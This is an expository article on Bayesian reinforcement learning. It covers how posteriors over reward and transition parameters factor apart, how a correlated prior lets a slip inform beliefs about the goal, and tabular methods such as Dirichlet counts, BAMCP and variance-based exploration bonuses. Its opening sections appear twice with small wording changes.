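# Bayesian reinforcement learning with separate beliefs about rewards and transitions

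## Rewards, transitions and the evidence for each

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a probability distribution over what it does not know about its task, and revises that distribution as evidence comes in. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining, traces the approach to the 1950s and 1960s, when Richard Bellman and others in operations research asked how to control a random process without knowing its probabilities.

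An agent can be uncertain about what earns reward and about how its actions change the world. Most of the literature deals only with the second kind of uncertainty. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) explain in their survey, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, that the dynamics of many domains are hard to model in advance, whereas the reward function comes from domain knowledge. When the reward is also uncertain, it matters which observations are evidence about rewards and which are evidence about transitions. In the simplest setting, each observation is evidence about only one of the two, so an agent can learn everything about how the world works without learning anything about what it is supposed to achieve.

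### The model and its two unknowns

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice with a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. For a robot crossing a field, the state is its position and the actions are steps in various directions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. For example, a step to the left might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was. The reward function gives a number, or a distribution over numbers, for each state and action, say 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

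A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards the robot receives by following it, often with later rewards counting for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. If the robot knew the whole MDP, it could find an optimal policy by computation alone.

Let η be the unknown parameters of the transition function and θ the parameters of the reward function. The transition function P(s′ | s, a, η) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward function R(r | s, a, θ) gives the probability of reward r for taking action a in state s. A reward reading is a numerical reward that the agent observes. Rewards can also accrue unobserved, as when a robot does something useful for its owner but never observes the reward's value.

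### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior is the agent's probability distribution over θ and η before it takes a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence under a given θ and η. To compute the posterior using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each pair of θ and η by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

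Suppose the robot thinks the ground is either icy or dry, with probability 0.5 each, and that it slips on half its steps on ice and a tenth of its steps on dry ground. It then slips on its next step. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of a slip gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for ice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for dry ground, which rescale to 0.83 and 0.17. If a slip were equally likely on both surfaces, both priors would be multiplied by the same number, and rescaling would return them to 0.5. Evidence is uninformative when it has the same likelihood under every candidate value, because the posterior then equals the prior.

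Besides a belief, the agent needs a way to choose actions that considers both the reward and the information each action may provide. The Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) includes the agent's current posterior in the state, so each step updates both the agent's position and its belief. The best policy in this enlarged MDP is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected return under the prior, accounting for the value of what the agent learns as it acts.

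Posterior sampling (PSRL) is an alternative that needs less computation. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) adopted it from earlier work and analysed it in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. At the start of each fixed-length episode, the agent draws one MDP from its posterior and follows that MDP's optimal policy until the episode ends.

### Why the two beliefs stay apart

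Both methods need the posterior over θ and η together. Let h be the history: every state the agent has visited, every action it has taken and every reward reading it has received. The probability of the whole history is a product with one term for each thing that happened:

p(h | θ, η) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, η) × R(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, θ)

Here p(s₀), the probability of the starting state, does not depend on θ or η, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the agent picks action aₜ after seeing the history hₜ.

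The action terms depend on neither θ nor η, because the agent chooses each action without access to their true values, using only the history and perhaps some random numbers of its own. Each action term therefore multiplies every hypothesis by the same amount, and rescaling removes it. For this reason, Masini, Viscardi and Baccini (2026), in *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS*, drop the policy from their likelihood for the transition parameters. Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*, states more generally that if the prior does not depend on the policy, the posterior is the same for all policies that could have produced the data. The policy still affects which data the agent gets. The result also holds for posterior sampling, where the agent acts on a θ drawn at random from its own posterior, because the draw carries no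 information about the true θ beyond what is in the history.

An agent can mistakenly treat its own actions as evidence about rewards. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The agent has a model of an expert who always knows where the prize is, so in that model the choice of box 1 proves that the prize is in box 1. If the agent picks box 1 at random and treats the pick as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain of a prize, when the right probability is still one half. They write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". The agent can learn from the expert's actions because the expert knew where the prize was.

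With the action terms gone, only transition terms and reward terms remain. Suppose the prior has product form, p(θ, η) = p(θ) × p(η), which is to say that the agent regards the two unknowns as independent. Then the terms sort themselves into two groups:

p(θ, η | h) ∝ [ p(θ) × ∏ₜ R(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, θ) ] × [ p(η) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, η) ]

θ appears only in the first bracket and η only in the second, so the posterior is also a product of a belief about θ and a belief about η. For a history of any length, observed state changes update only the belief about η, and reward readings update only the belief about θ.

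The result goes back at least to Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, which first appeared in 1999. They make a stronger assumption, called parameter independence, under which the prior is a product over every state and action, with one factor for the transitions there and another for the rewards. They show that Bayes' rule preserves this form too. The agent then has many small, unrelated estimation problems to solve, such as how often a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. This saves a lot of computation, which is probably why Ghavamzadeh and colleagues can describe independence between parameters as a common assumption. The split also appears in *Beyond Markovian*, a 2025 paper that applies Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning to reasoning in language models. Its posterior over MDPs has a separate factor for the likelihood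 of the observed rewards given the trajectory.

Rewards often depend on the next state s′ as well as on the agent's action. The reward term then becomes R(r | s, a, s′, θ), and θ is still its only unknown because the agent has observed s′. In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) use a more general model that draws the reward and the next state jointly. The joint distribution always factors into a transition term times a reward term, so the two kinds of terms can still be grouped separately as long as separate parameters govern them.

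If the agent does not observe rewards, the history contains only states and actions, the terms in R disappear, and the first bracket reduces to p(θ). The posterior over θ then equals the prior however long the history is, even if rewards were accruing the whole time. The robot ends up with an excellent map of the field, but its beliefs about where the goal is have not changed. Econometricians know this situation from models whose data leave some parameter undetermined. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model given a proper prior, but that for some quantities the prior and the posterior will be identical.

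### Icy ground: how a slip can be evidence about the goal

The separation can break if the likelihood of some evidence involves both θ and η. For example, the route an expert takes depends both on what the expert wants and on where each action leads. A correlated prior can also break the separation, and this is easier to overlook because it leaves every term in the likelihood unchanged.

Go back to the robot and change what it believes at the outset. Either the ground is icy and the goal is on the left, or the ground is dry and the goal is on the right, with probability 0.5 each. The slip probabilities are still 0.5 on ice and 0.1 on dry ground. The robot slips once:

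p(goal left | slip) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83

The first slip has raised the probability that the goal is on the left from 0.5 to 0.83, even though the robot has not seen any reward. A second slip would raise it to 0.96. If the robot had not slipped on the first step, the probability would have dropped to 0.36. Under a prior that gives each of the four combinations of ground and goal a probability of 0.25, a slip still raises the probability of ice to 0.83, but the probability that the goal is on the left stays at 0.5.

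What happens in the correlated case is easiest to see from a formula that holds whenever the history contains no evidence directly about θ:

p(θ | h) = ∑ p(θ | η) × p(η | h), summed over the possible values of η

The history changes only the second factor. The first, the probability of each reward function given the dynamics, comes from the prior and stays fixed. This limits what the robot can learn about the reward. Suppose the goal is on the left in only 80% of cases with ice, and on the right in 80% of cases with dry ground. One slip then moves the belief in "left" to 0.70, and further slips can't raise it above 0.80.

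Statisticians disagree about whether to call this learning. Dennis Lindley observed in 1971, as quoted in Gustafson's *Concluding Thoughts*, that when the prior ties a parameter strongly to others, data that do not involve the parameter can provide a lot of information about it. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, reply that data only ever update the parameter that appears in the likelihood, and that reporting the other posterior as a finding about the other parameter misleads the reader. I think Lindley's description is the useful one for an agent that has to act, because the robot should now walk left, given what it believes. But the warning still applies, because if the prior is wrong about ice and goals going together, further slips make the robot more confident in the error, and walking on the ice will never expose it.

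## Rewards, transitions and the evidence for each

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a probability distribution over what it does not know about its task and revises that distribution as evidence comes in. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining, traces the approach to the 1950s and 1960s, when Richard Bellman and others in operations research asked how to control a random process without knowing its probabilities.

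An agent can be uncertain about what earns reward and about how its actions change the world. Most of the literature covers only the second. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) explain in their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that the dynamics of many domains are hard to model in advance, whereas the reward function comes from domain knowledge. When the reward is also uncertain, it matters which observations are evidence about rewards and which are evidence about transitions. In the simplest setting, each observation is evidence about only one of the two, so an agent can learn everything about how the world works without learning anything about what earns reward.

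### The model and its two unknowns

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice using a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. For a robot crossing a field, the state is its position and the actions are steps in various directions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. For example, a step left might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was. The reward function gives a number, or a distribution over numbers, for each state and action, such as 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

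A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, often with later rewards counting for less, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. If the robot knew the whole MDP, it could compute an optimal policy without learning anything more.

Let η be the unknown parameters of the transition function and θ the parameters of the reward function. The transition function P(s′ | s, a, η) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward function R(r | s, a, θ) gives the probability that this action yields reward r. A reward reading is a numerical reward that the agent observes. Rewards can also accrue unobserved, as when a robot helps its owner but never receives a number for it.

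### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior is the agent's probability distribution over θ and η before it considers a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence under a given θ and η. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each pair of θ and η by its likelihood, then rescaling so that the results add up to one.

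Suppose the robot initially believes that the ground is icy or dry with probability 0.5 each, and that it slips on half its steps on ice and a tenth of its steps on dry ground. It takes a step and slips. Multiplying each prior probability by the likelihood of a slip gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for ice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for dry ground, which rescale to 0.83 and 0.17. If a slip were equally likely on both surfaces, the update would multiply both probabilities by the same number, and rescaling would return them to 0.5. Evidence that has the same likelihood under every candidate value is uninformative, so it leaves the posterior equal to the prior.

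A belief about rewards and transitions does not by itself determine how to act, because an action may be worth taking for the information it provides as well as the reward it earns. The Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) handles this by including the agent's current posterior in the state, so each step leads to a new position and an updated belief. The best policy in this enlarged MDP is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected return under the prior, counting the value of what the agent learns.

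Posterior sampling (PSRL) is an alternative that requires less computation. At the start of each episode, a run of fixed length, the agent draws one MDP from its posterior and follows that MDP's optimal policy until the episode ends. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) adopted the method from earlier work and analysed it in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*.

### Why the two beliefs stay apart

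Both methods need the posterior over θ and η together. Let h be the history: every state the agent has visited, every action it has taken and every reward reading it has received. The probability of the whole history is a product with one term for each thing that happened:

p(h | θ, η) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | hₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, η) × R(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, θ) ]

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, which does not depend on θ or η, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the agent picks action aₜ after seeing the history hₜ.

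The action terms depend on neither θ nor η, because the agent chooses each action without access to their true values, using only the history and perhaps some random numbers of its own. Each action term therefore multiplies every hypothesis by the same amount, and rescaling removes it. Masini, Viscardi and Baccini (2026), in *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS*, drop the policy from their likelihood for the transition parameters in this way. Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*, states the general result: if the prior does not depend on the policy, the posterior is the same for all policies that could have produced the data. The policy affects the posterior only through the data the agent collects. This also holds for posterior sampling, where the agent acts on a θ drawn at random from its own posterior, because the draw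 carries no information about the true θ beyond what is already in the history.

An agent can mistakenly treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The agent has a model of an expert who always knows where the prize is, so in that model the choice of box 1 proves that the prize is in box 1. If the agent picks box 1 at random and treats the pick as the expert's, it becomes certain of a prize, when the right probability is still one half. They conclude that an agent can learn from its own actions only by observing their effects. It can also learn from the expert's choice of action, because the expert knew where the prize was.

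With the action terms gone, only transition terms and reward terms remain. Suppose the prior has product form, p(θ, η) = p(θ) × p(η), which is to say that the agent regards the two unknowns as independent. Then the terms sort themselves into two groups:

p(θ, η | h) ∝ [ p(θ) × ∏ₜ R(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, θ) ] × [ p(η) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, η) ]

Of the two parameters, only θ appears in the first bracket and only η in the second, so the posterior also has product form. Observed state changes update only the belief about η, and reward readings update only the belief about θ, for a history of any length.

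The result goes back at least to Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), whose *Model based Bayesian Exploration* first appeared in 1999. Under their stronger assumption, which they call parameter independence, the prior is a product over every state and action, with one factor for the transitions there and another for the rewards. They show that Bayes' rule preserves this form too. The agent then has only small, unrelated estimation problems to solve, such as how often a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. This makes learning much simpler, which is probably why independence between parameters is a common assumption, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe it. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), which applies Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning to language models' reasoning, also uses a posterior over MDPs with a separate factor for the likelihood of the observed rewards given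 the trajectory.

Rewards often depend on the next state as well as on the action, and the argument still holds in that case. The reward term becomes R(r | s, a, s′, θ), and since the agent has observed s′, θ is still its only unknown. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general model that draws the reward and the next state jointly. Their joint probability can always be written as a transition term times a reward term, and the two brackets remain as long as separate parameters govern the two terms.

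If the agent does not observe rewards, the history contains only states and actions. The terms in R disappear, and the first bracket reduces to p(θ). The posterior over θ therefore equals the prior however many steps the agent takes, even if rewards have been accruing the whole time. The robot learns an accurate map of the field, but its beliefs about where the goal is do not change. Econometricians encounter the same situation in models whose data leave some parameter undetermined. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model given a proper prior, but that the prior and the posterior will be identical for some quantities.

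### Icy ground: how a slip can be evidence about the goal

Evidence can break the separation if its likelihood depends on both θ and η. For example, the route an expert takes depends on both what the expert wants and where each action leads. A correlated prior can also break the separation, and it is easier to overlook because it doesn't change the likelihood.

Go back to the robot and change what it believes at the outset. Either the ground is icy and the goal is on the left, or the ground is dry and the goal is on the right, with probability 0.5 each. The slip probabilities are still 0.5 on ice and 0.1 on dry ground. The robot slips once:

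p(goal left | slip) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83

The slip has raised the probability that the goal is on the left from 0.5 to 0.83, even though the robot has not seen any reward. A second slip would raise it to 0.96. If the robot had taken the first step without slipping, the probability would have dropped to 0.36. Under a prior that gives each of the four combinations of ground and goal a probability of 0.25, a slip still raises the probability of ice to 0.83, but the probability that the goal is on the left stays at 0.5.

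A formula that holds whenever the likelihood of the history does not involve θ makes the mechanism plain:

p(θ | h) = ∑ p(θ | η) × p(η | h), summed over the possible values of η

The history changes only the second factor. The first factor, the probability of each reward function under given dynamics, comes from the prior and stays fixed, which limits how far the robot's belief about the reward can move. Suppose the goal is on the left in only 80% of icy fields and on the right in 80% of dry ones. One slip then raises the probability of "left" to 0.70, and no number of slips can raise it above 0.80.

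Statisticians disagree about whether to call this learning. Lindley observed in 1971, in a passage that Gustafson quotes in *Concluding Thoughts*, that data that do not involve a parameter can still provide a lot of information about it if the prior ties it strongly to others. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, answer that data update only the parameters that the likelihood identifies, and that anyone using the posterior for the other parameters should be warned of this. For an agent that has to act, Lindley's description is more useful, because the robot should now lean left given its beliefs. But the warning still applies. If the prior is wrong that ice and goals go together, further slips will make the robot more confident in the error, and walking on the ice will never reveal it.

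The correlation also works in the other direction. This robot would infer from a reward reading on the left that the ground is icy, before it had slipped. Neither Bayes' rule nor posterior sampling requires beliefs about rewards and transitions to be independent. Goo and Hong prove their performance guarantee for arbitrary joint priors, under which an observation of one component may shift beliefs about any other. Several of the sharpest earlier guarantees had assumed independence. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) is an extreme case, giving the MDP a single parameter vector that determines both rewards and transitions. Product form is therefore a modelling choice that needs to be justified.

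### When interaction cannot update the reward posterior

Interaction can change the belief about the reward even when the likelihood does not contain θ, as it did for the goal in the icy field. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give Dawid's 1979 definition, under which a parameter is nonidentifiable if the data are independent of it once the other parameters are known. The goal in the icy field meets this definition. Sosa and colleagues note that a nonidentifiable parameter's posterior can still differ from its prior.

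The exact test averages over η before it looks at θ:

p(h | θ) = ∫ p(h | θ, η) × p(η | θ) dη

Interaction cannot update the reward posterior if and only if, for every history h that some policy could produce, p(h | θ) is the same for every θ that the prior does not rule out. This follows from Bayes' rule, p(θ | h) = p(θ) × p(h | θ) / p(h), because the posterior equals the prior exactly when p(h | θ) does not vary across those θ. The integral for p(h | θ) weights η by p(η | θ), so a prior that correlates θ and η can make p(h | θ) vary with θ. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) describes the same step for statistical models in general, where averaging the likelihood over the identified parameter, given the unidentified one, allows the data to be informative about the unidentified parameter.

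On the icy field, the probability of a slip on the first step is 0.5 if the goal is on the left and 0.1 if it is on the right, so a slip is evidence about where the goal is. Under the prior with four equally likely combinations, the probability of a slip is 0.3 for either goal location, and every longer history is also equally probable for both.

The condition always holds if the prior has product form and the agent receives no reward readings. Neither requirement is strictly necessary. Reward readings are uninformative if all the candidate reward functions agree about every place the agent can reach. A prior correlation between rewards and transitions has no effect if it involves only transitions the agent can never try, such as those on the far bank of a river it cannot cross. For the guarantee to hold, however, the absence of reward readings must be complete. If the state includes a score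 counter, or the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, the state changes depend on θ and so give the agent information about rewards.

An agent that meets the condition needs evidence about θ from outside ordinary interaction, or some way to obtain readings. Researchers have worked with a range of sources:

- reward readings that arrive at every step, as in the standard setting
- rewards recorded in past data or during training, when the agent will see none at test time
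- readings that the agent has to request, sometimes at a cost
- a person's preference between two stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations, and the actions of a person whom the agent is assisting
- the proxy reward, meaning the reward function a designer wrote down, which may differ from what the designer wants
- feedback that the agent is itself able to influence

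## Tabular Bayes-adaptive planning with separate counts

The oldest methods in Bayesian reinforcement learning assume that there is a small, finite set of states and actions and that the agent observes a reward at every step. For each state-action pair, the agent separately records where the action has led and what reward it has earned. Its beliefs about transitions and rewards are two separate tables of numbers, which it can update with little more than addition. Planning is far harder because each possible observation leads to a different belief.

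### From adaptive control to the Bayes-adaptive MDP

Bellman's early work concerned bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and its choices do not change any state. A chapter by Nikos Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describes how researchers in the early 1960s extended this work to problems with many states, where the agent knew neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. J. J. Martin's 1967 book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* surveys that period, when the subject was still called adaptive control.

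By 1999, almost every reinforcement learning method that learned a model of its environment kept only one best estimate of it. Dearden and colleagues replaced that estimate with a full posterior over transitions and rewards, using about the same amount of computation. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, kept a similar posterior but chose actions more simply, by drawing one model from it per episode. Michael Duff's 2002 thesis set out the Bayes-adaptive MDP in the form that later work uses.

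Dearden and Strens treated the reward as unknown, but most of their successors assumed it was known, because designers can usually supply the reward function. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the example of an online retailer that knows the profit on every item but not how a customer will react to a product suggestion. A known reward also makes planning easier, since the agent only has to track its belief about transitions.

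The assumption is also less restrictive than it looks, because an unknown reward can often be rewritten as an unknown transition. Suppose an action sometimes produces a coin. As long as the agent can see the coin, the state can record whether one has just appeared, and the designer can fix the reward at 1 for states where it has. The unknown chance of a reward then becomes an unknown chance of reaching one of those states.

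The opposite assumption is less common. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, study problems where the agent knows each transition in advance or learns it after one try, but may have to learn the rewards. Their agent holds beliefs directly about the long-run value of each action, so it has no separate belief about θ.

### Counting outcomes

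For one state-action pair, the unknown transition parameters are a list of probabilities, one for each possible next state. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over such lists, with one positive number, called a count, for each next state. If there are two possible next states, every split of the probability between them is equally likely under Dirichlet(1,1). When the agent observes a transition, it adds 1 to the count for the state it reached. The estimated probability of a next state is its count divided by the sum of all the counts.

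The Dirichlet prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, so the agent only has to store the counts. If the reward is always 0 or 1, the agent can use a Beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution for two outcomes. For a longer list of possible rewards, it can use a Dirichlet distribution with one count per value, as Dearden and colleagues did.

Suppose an action can lead to state A or state B and pays 0 or 1. The agent starts with Dirichlet(1,1) for the next state and Beta(1,1) for the reward, then tries the action three times:

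| Observation | Dirichlet (A, B) | Probability of A | Beta (reward 1, reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (1,1) | 0.50 | (1,1) | 0.50 |
| State A, reward 1 | (2,1) | 0.67 | (2,1) | 0.67 |
| State A, reward 0 | (3,1) | 0.75 | (2,2) | 0.50 |
| State B, reward 1 | (3,2) | 0.60 | (3,2) | 0.60 |

The two beliefs end with the same numbers by coincidence. They are quite different after the second try. If the agent did not observe the rewards, the Dirichlet column would be the same, but the Beta distribution would stay at (1,1).

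Rewards that can take any numerical value need a different distribution. Strens models the reward for each pair as Gaussian with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. A uniform prior on σ causes trouble, because a Gaussian centred on a single reading fits it better and better, without limit, as σ shrinks towards zero. Strens therefore puts the prior on the inverse standard deviation, ψ = 1/σ:

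f(ψ) ∝ ψ × exp(−ψ²σ₀²/2)

This is a form of prior on the precision, although that word usually means 1/σ². The density peaks where σ equals σ₀, the designer's guess at the spread of the rewards, and falls rapidly as σ approaches zero. To draw a reward model after n readings, the agent draws σ from its posterior, then μ from a Gaussian centred on the average reading with variance σ²/n. Neither draw depends on state changes, because Strens assumes that rewards are independent of transitions.

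Dirichlet counts can learn slowly when there are many states. With 1,000 possible next states and a starting count of 1 for each, an agent that has reached the same state 100 times in a row gives it a probability of only 101/1,100, or about 9%. Most actions lead to only a few states, so Dearden and colleagues also use a prior under which only a small subset of next states is possible. Strens goes further and allows at most one next state that the agent has not yet seen.

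### The Bellman equation over states and beliefs

Let b_θ be the agent's belief about rewards and b_η its belief about transitions. The highest expected return from state s satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s, b_θ, b_η) = maxₐ [ r̄(s, a) + γ ∑ P̄(s′ | s, a) × R̄(r | s, a) × V(s′, b_θ′, b_η′) ], summed over next states s′ and readings r

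Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bars mark averages over the current belief, so r̄ is the expected reward, P̄ is the probability of each next state, and R̄ is the probability of each reading. The agent would hold beliefs b_θ′ and b_η′ after observing r and s′.

In this equation, the reward posterior determines the expected immediate reward and the probability of each reading, and hence of each later belief about rewards. The transition posterior gives the probability of each next state, and the observed next state determines the later belief about transitions. Exploration needs no separate rule because an action that improves later decisions leads to beliefs with higher values.

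After its three tries in the example above, the agent faces four possible outcomes if it tries the action again. With probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 it reaches A and receives 1, and its beliefs become Dirichlet(4,2) and Beta(4,2). Each of the other three outcomes leads to a different pair of beliefs. If the agent knew the reward function, it would have only two outcomes to consider.

There are also only two if the reward is hidden, because b_θ′ then always equals b_θ. If the prior also has product form, the agent should plan as if the average reward function were the true one. Exploration can still be worthwhile, but only for what it reveals about transitions.

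The number of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With a known reward, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count |S|ᵗ reachable combinations of state and belief after t steps, where |S| is the number of states. For five states and ten steps, that is about 9.8 million. If the agent also observes one of two reward values at each step, there are ten outcomes per step and ten billion combinations. Some of these coincide, since the order of observations does not affect the counts, but too many remain. Over an infinite horizon there are infinitely many, and *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that an exact solution is possible only for a finite horizon from a given state and set of counts.

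Dearden and colleagues avoided the full equation by estimating how much the agent would gain from learning the true value of one action. Suppose the best-looking action is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth either 0 or 16 with equal probability, for an expected value of 8. Learning that the second action is worth 16 would let the agent gain 6 by switching, and learning that it is worth 0 would change nothing, so the information is worth 3 on average. The agent adds this to the expected value and tries the second action, because the total of 11 is more than 10. If the possible values were 4 and 12, the information would be worth only 1, and the agent would stay with the first action because the total would be 9. The method treats a single try as if it revealed the exact value, and it ignores information that is useful only in combination with later discoveries.

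### Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning

Sampling offers a way to look further ahead. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), which builds a tree of possible futures from the agent's current position. Each node in the tree is a history of states and actions. Before every real action, the algorithm runs many simulations, each with these steps:

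1. Draw one transition function from the current posterior.
2. At each node, choose the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the action's average return in earlier simulations, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the simulations have tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions with few tries.
3. Draw the next state from the transition function chosen in step 1, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree.
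4. Add that history to the tree, and estimate its value by following a simple default policy until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
5. Update the average return of every action along the path.

When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return. It observes the real result, updates its posterior and plans again.

The simulations account for the value of learning without updating the belief, because the tree sorts the sampled models in a way that has the same effect as Bayes' rule. If the robot gives ice and dry ground a probability of 0.5 each, about 500 of 1,000 simulations of its first step draw ice, and the robot slips in 250 of them. The other 500 draw dry ground, and it slips in 50. Of the 300 simulations that reach the node for "slipped", 250 have icy ground, a share of 0.83. This is the posterior the robot would compute after a real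 slip, so action values at that node reflect what the robot would believe there.

Guez and colleagues prove that this holds in general and that BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows. The proof requires the action chosen at each node to be independent of the model sampled for that simulation.

Independent counts make the first step faster, because the algorithm only has to draw transition probabilities for the pairs that the simulation visits, not a whole transition function. In a 264-state maze with three flags to collect, this made planning 35 times faster. BAMCP averaged a total reward of 965 over 20,000 steps in that maze, against 818 for the next best method, Dearden's 1998 algorithm, which uses the value of information without learning a model. BAMCP also did best on the three other standard tasks, though on the easiest its lead was only 387.6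 to 386. Its guarantee is of little use for short planning times, and the search can take a long time to find the best policy if reaching high rewards means first crossing a region of low ones.

Guez and colleagues take the reward function as known, but in their largest experiment the agent has to find rewards. It moves freely on an infinite grid where each cell holds either a reward of 1 or no reward. Each row and column has an unknown parameter, and the probability of a reward in a cell is the product of its row and column parameters. A reward in one cell is therefore evidence about the rest of its row and column. Guez and colleagues treat the locations of the rewards as part of the dynamics, the same method as recording the coin in the state. The agent collected more reward when its prior matched the process that generated the grid than when the row and column parameters were swapped.

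A planner could also keep the two beliefs separate by drawing both θ and η in step 1 and branching the tree on reward readings as well as next states. It should branch only on readings that the agent will receive, because otherwise the plan would depend on information the agent never gets.

### Separate bonuses for reward and transition uncertainty

A cheaper approach is to plan with the average MDP under the current belief and add a bonus to the reward of any action whose consequences are uncertain. Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis proposed a bonus with one term for each kind of uncertainty in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, first published in 2010:

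bonus(s, a) = β_R × σ_R(s, a) + β_P × √( ∑ σ_P²(s′ | s, a) ), summed over next states s′

σ_R is the standard deviation of the expected reward under the agent's belief, and σ_P is the standard deviation of a transition probability. Both measure what the agent does not know, and they shrink with experience even if the world itself is random. In the worked example, three tries reduce σ_R from 0.29 to 0.20 and the square root in the second term from 0.41 to 0.28.

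β_R and β_P set the weight of each term. In the version for which Sorg and colleagues prove a performance guarantee, β_P is larger than β_R by a factor of γ|S|/(1 − γ), which is 95 for five states and γ = 0.95. Transition errors get more weight because a mistake about where an action leads can affect all the rewards that follow. The guarantee states that the agent acts nearly optimally, with high probability, on all but a limited number of steps. That number depends on how quickly the prior allows the agent to learn. If the agent knows that the world is deterministic, one try per state-action pair is enough.

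They first tested the bonus on the Chain, a standard problem with five states in a row. One action moves the agent forward and pays 10 at the far end, and the other returns it to the start and pays 2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and the two effects are swapped. Always moving forward is optimal and earns about 3,677 over 1,000 steps, but an agent that explores too little settles for the small, immediate reward. The table gives average totals over 500 runs under three priors:

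| Method | One slip probability for all pairs | One slip probability per action | Separate counts for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 3,645 | 3,637 | 3,465 |
| Bonus of 1/√n after n tries | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,462 |
| Bonus of 1/n after n tries | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,430 |
| Average MDP, no bonus | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 |
| BOSS | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 |
| BEETLE | 3,650 | 3,648 | 1,754 |

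BOSS draws several MDPs and plans as if the agent could choose which one applies in each state. BEETLE approximates the Bayes-optimal policy in advance. With standard errors of 20 to 50, the results show no clear difference between the variance bonus and the simpler count-based bonuses. This is expected with separate counts, because the variance of the transition probabilities is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tries.

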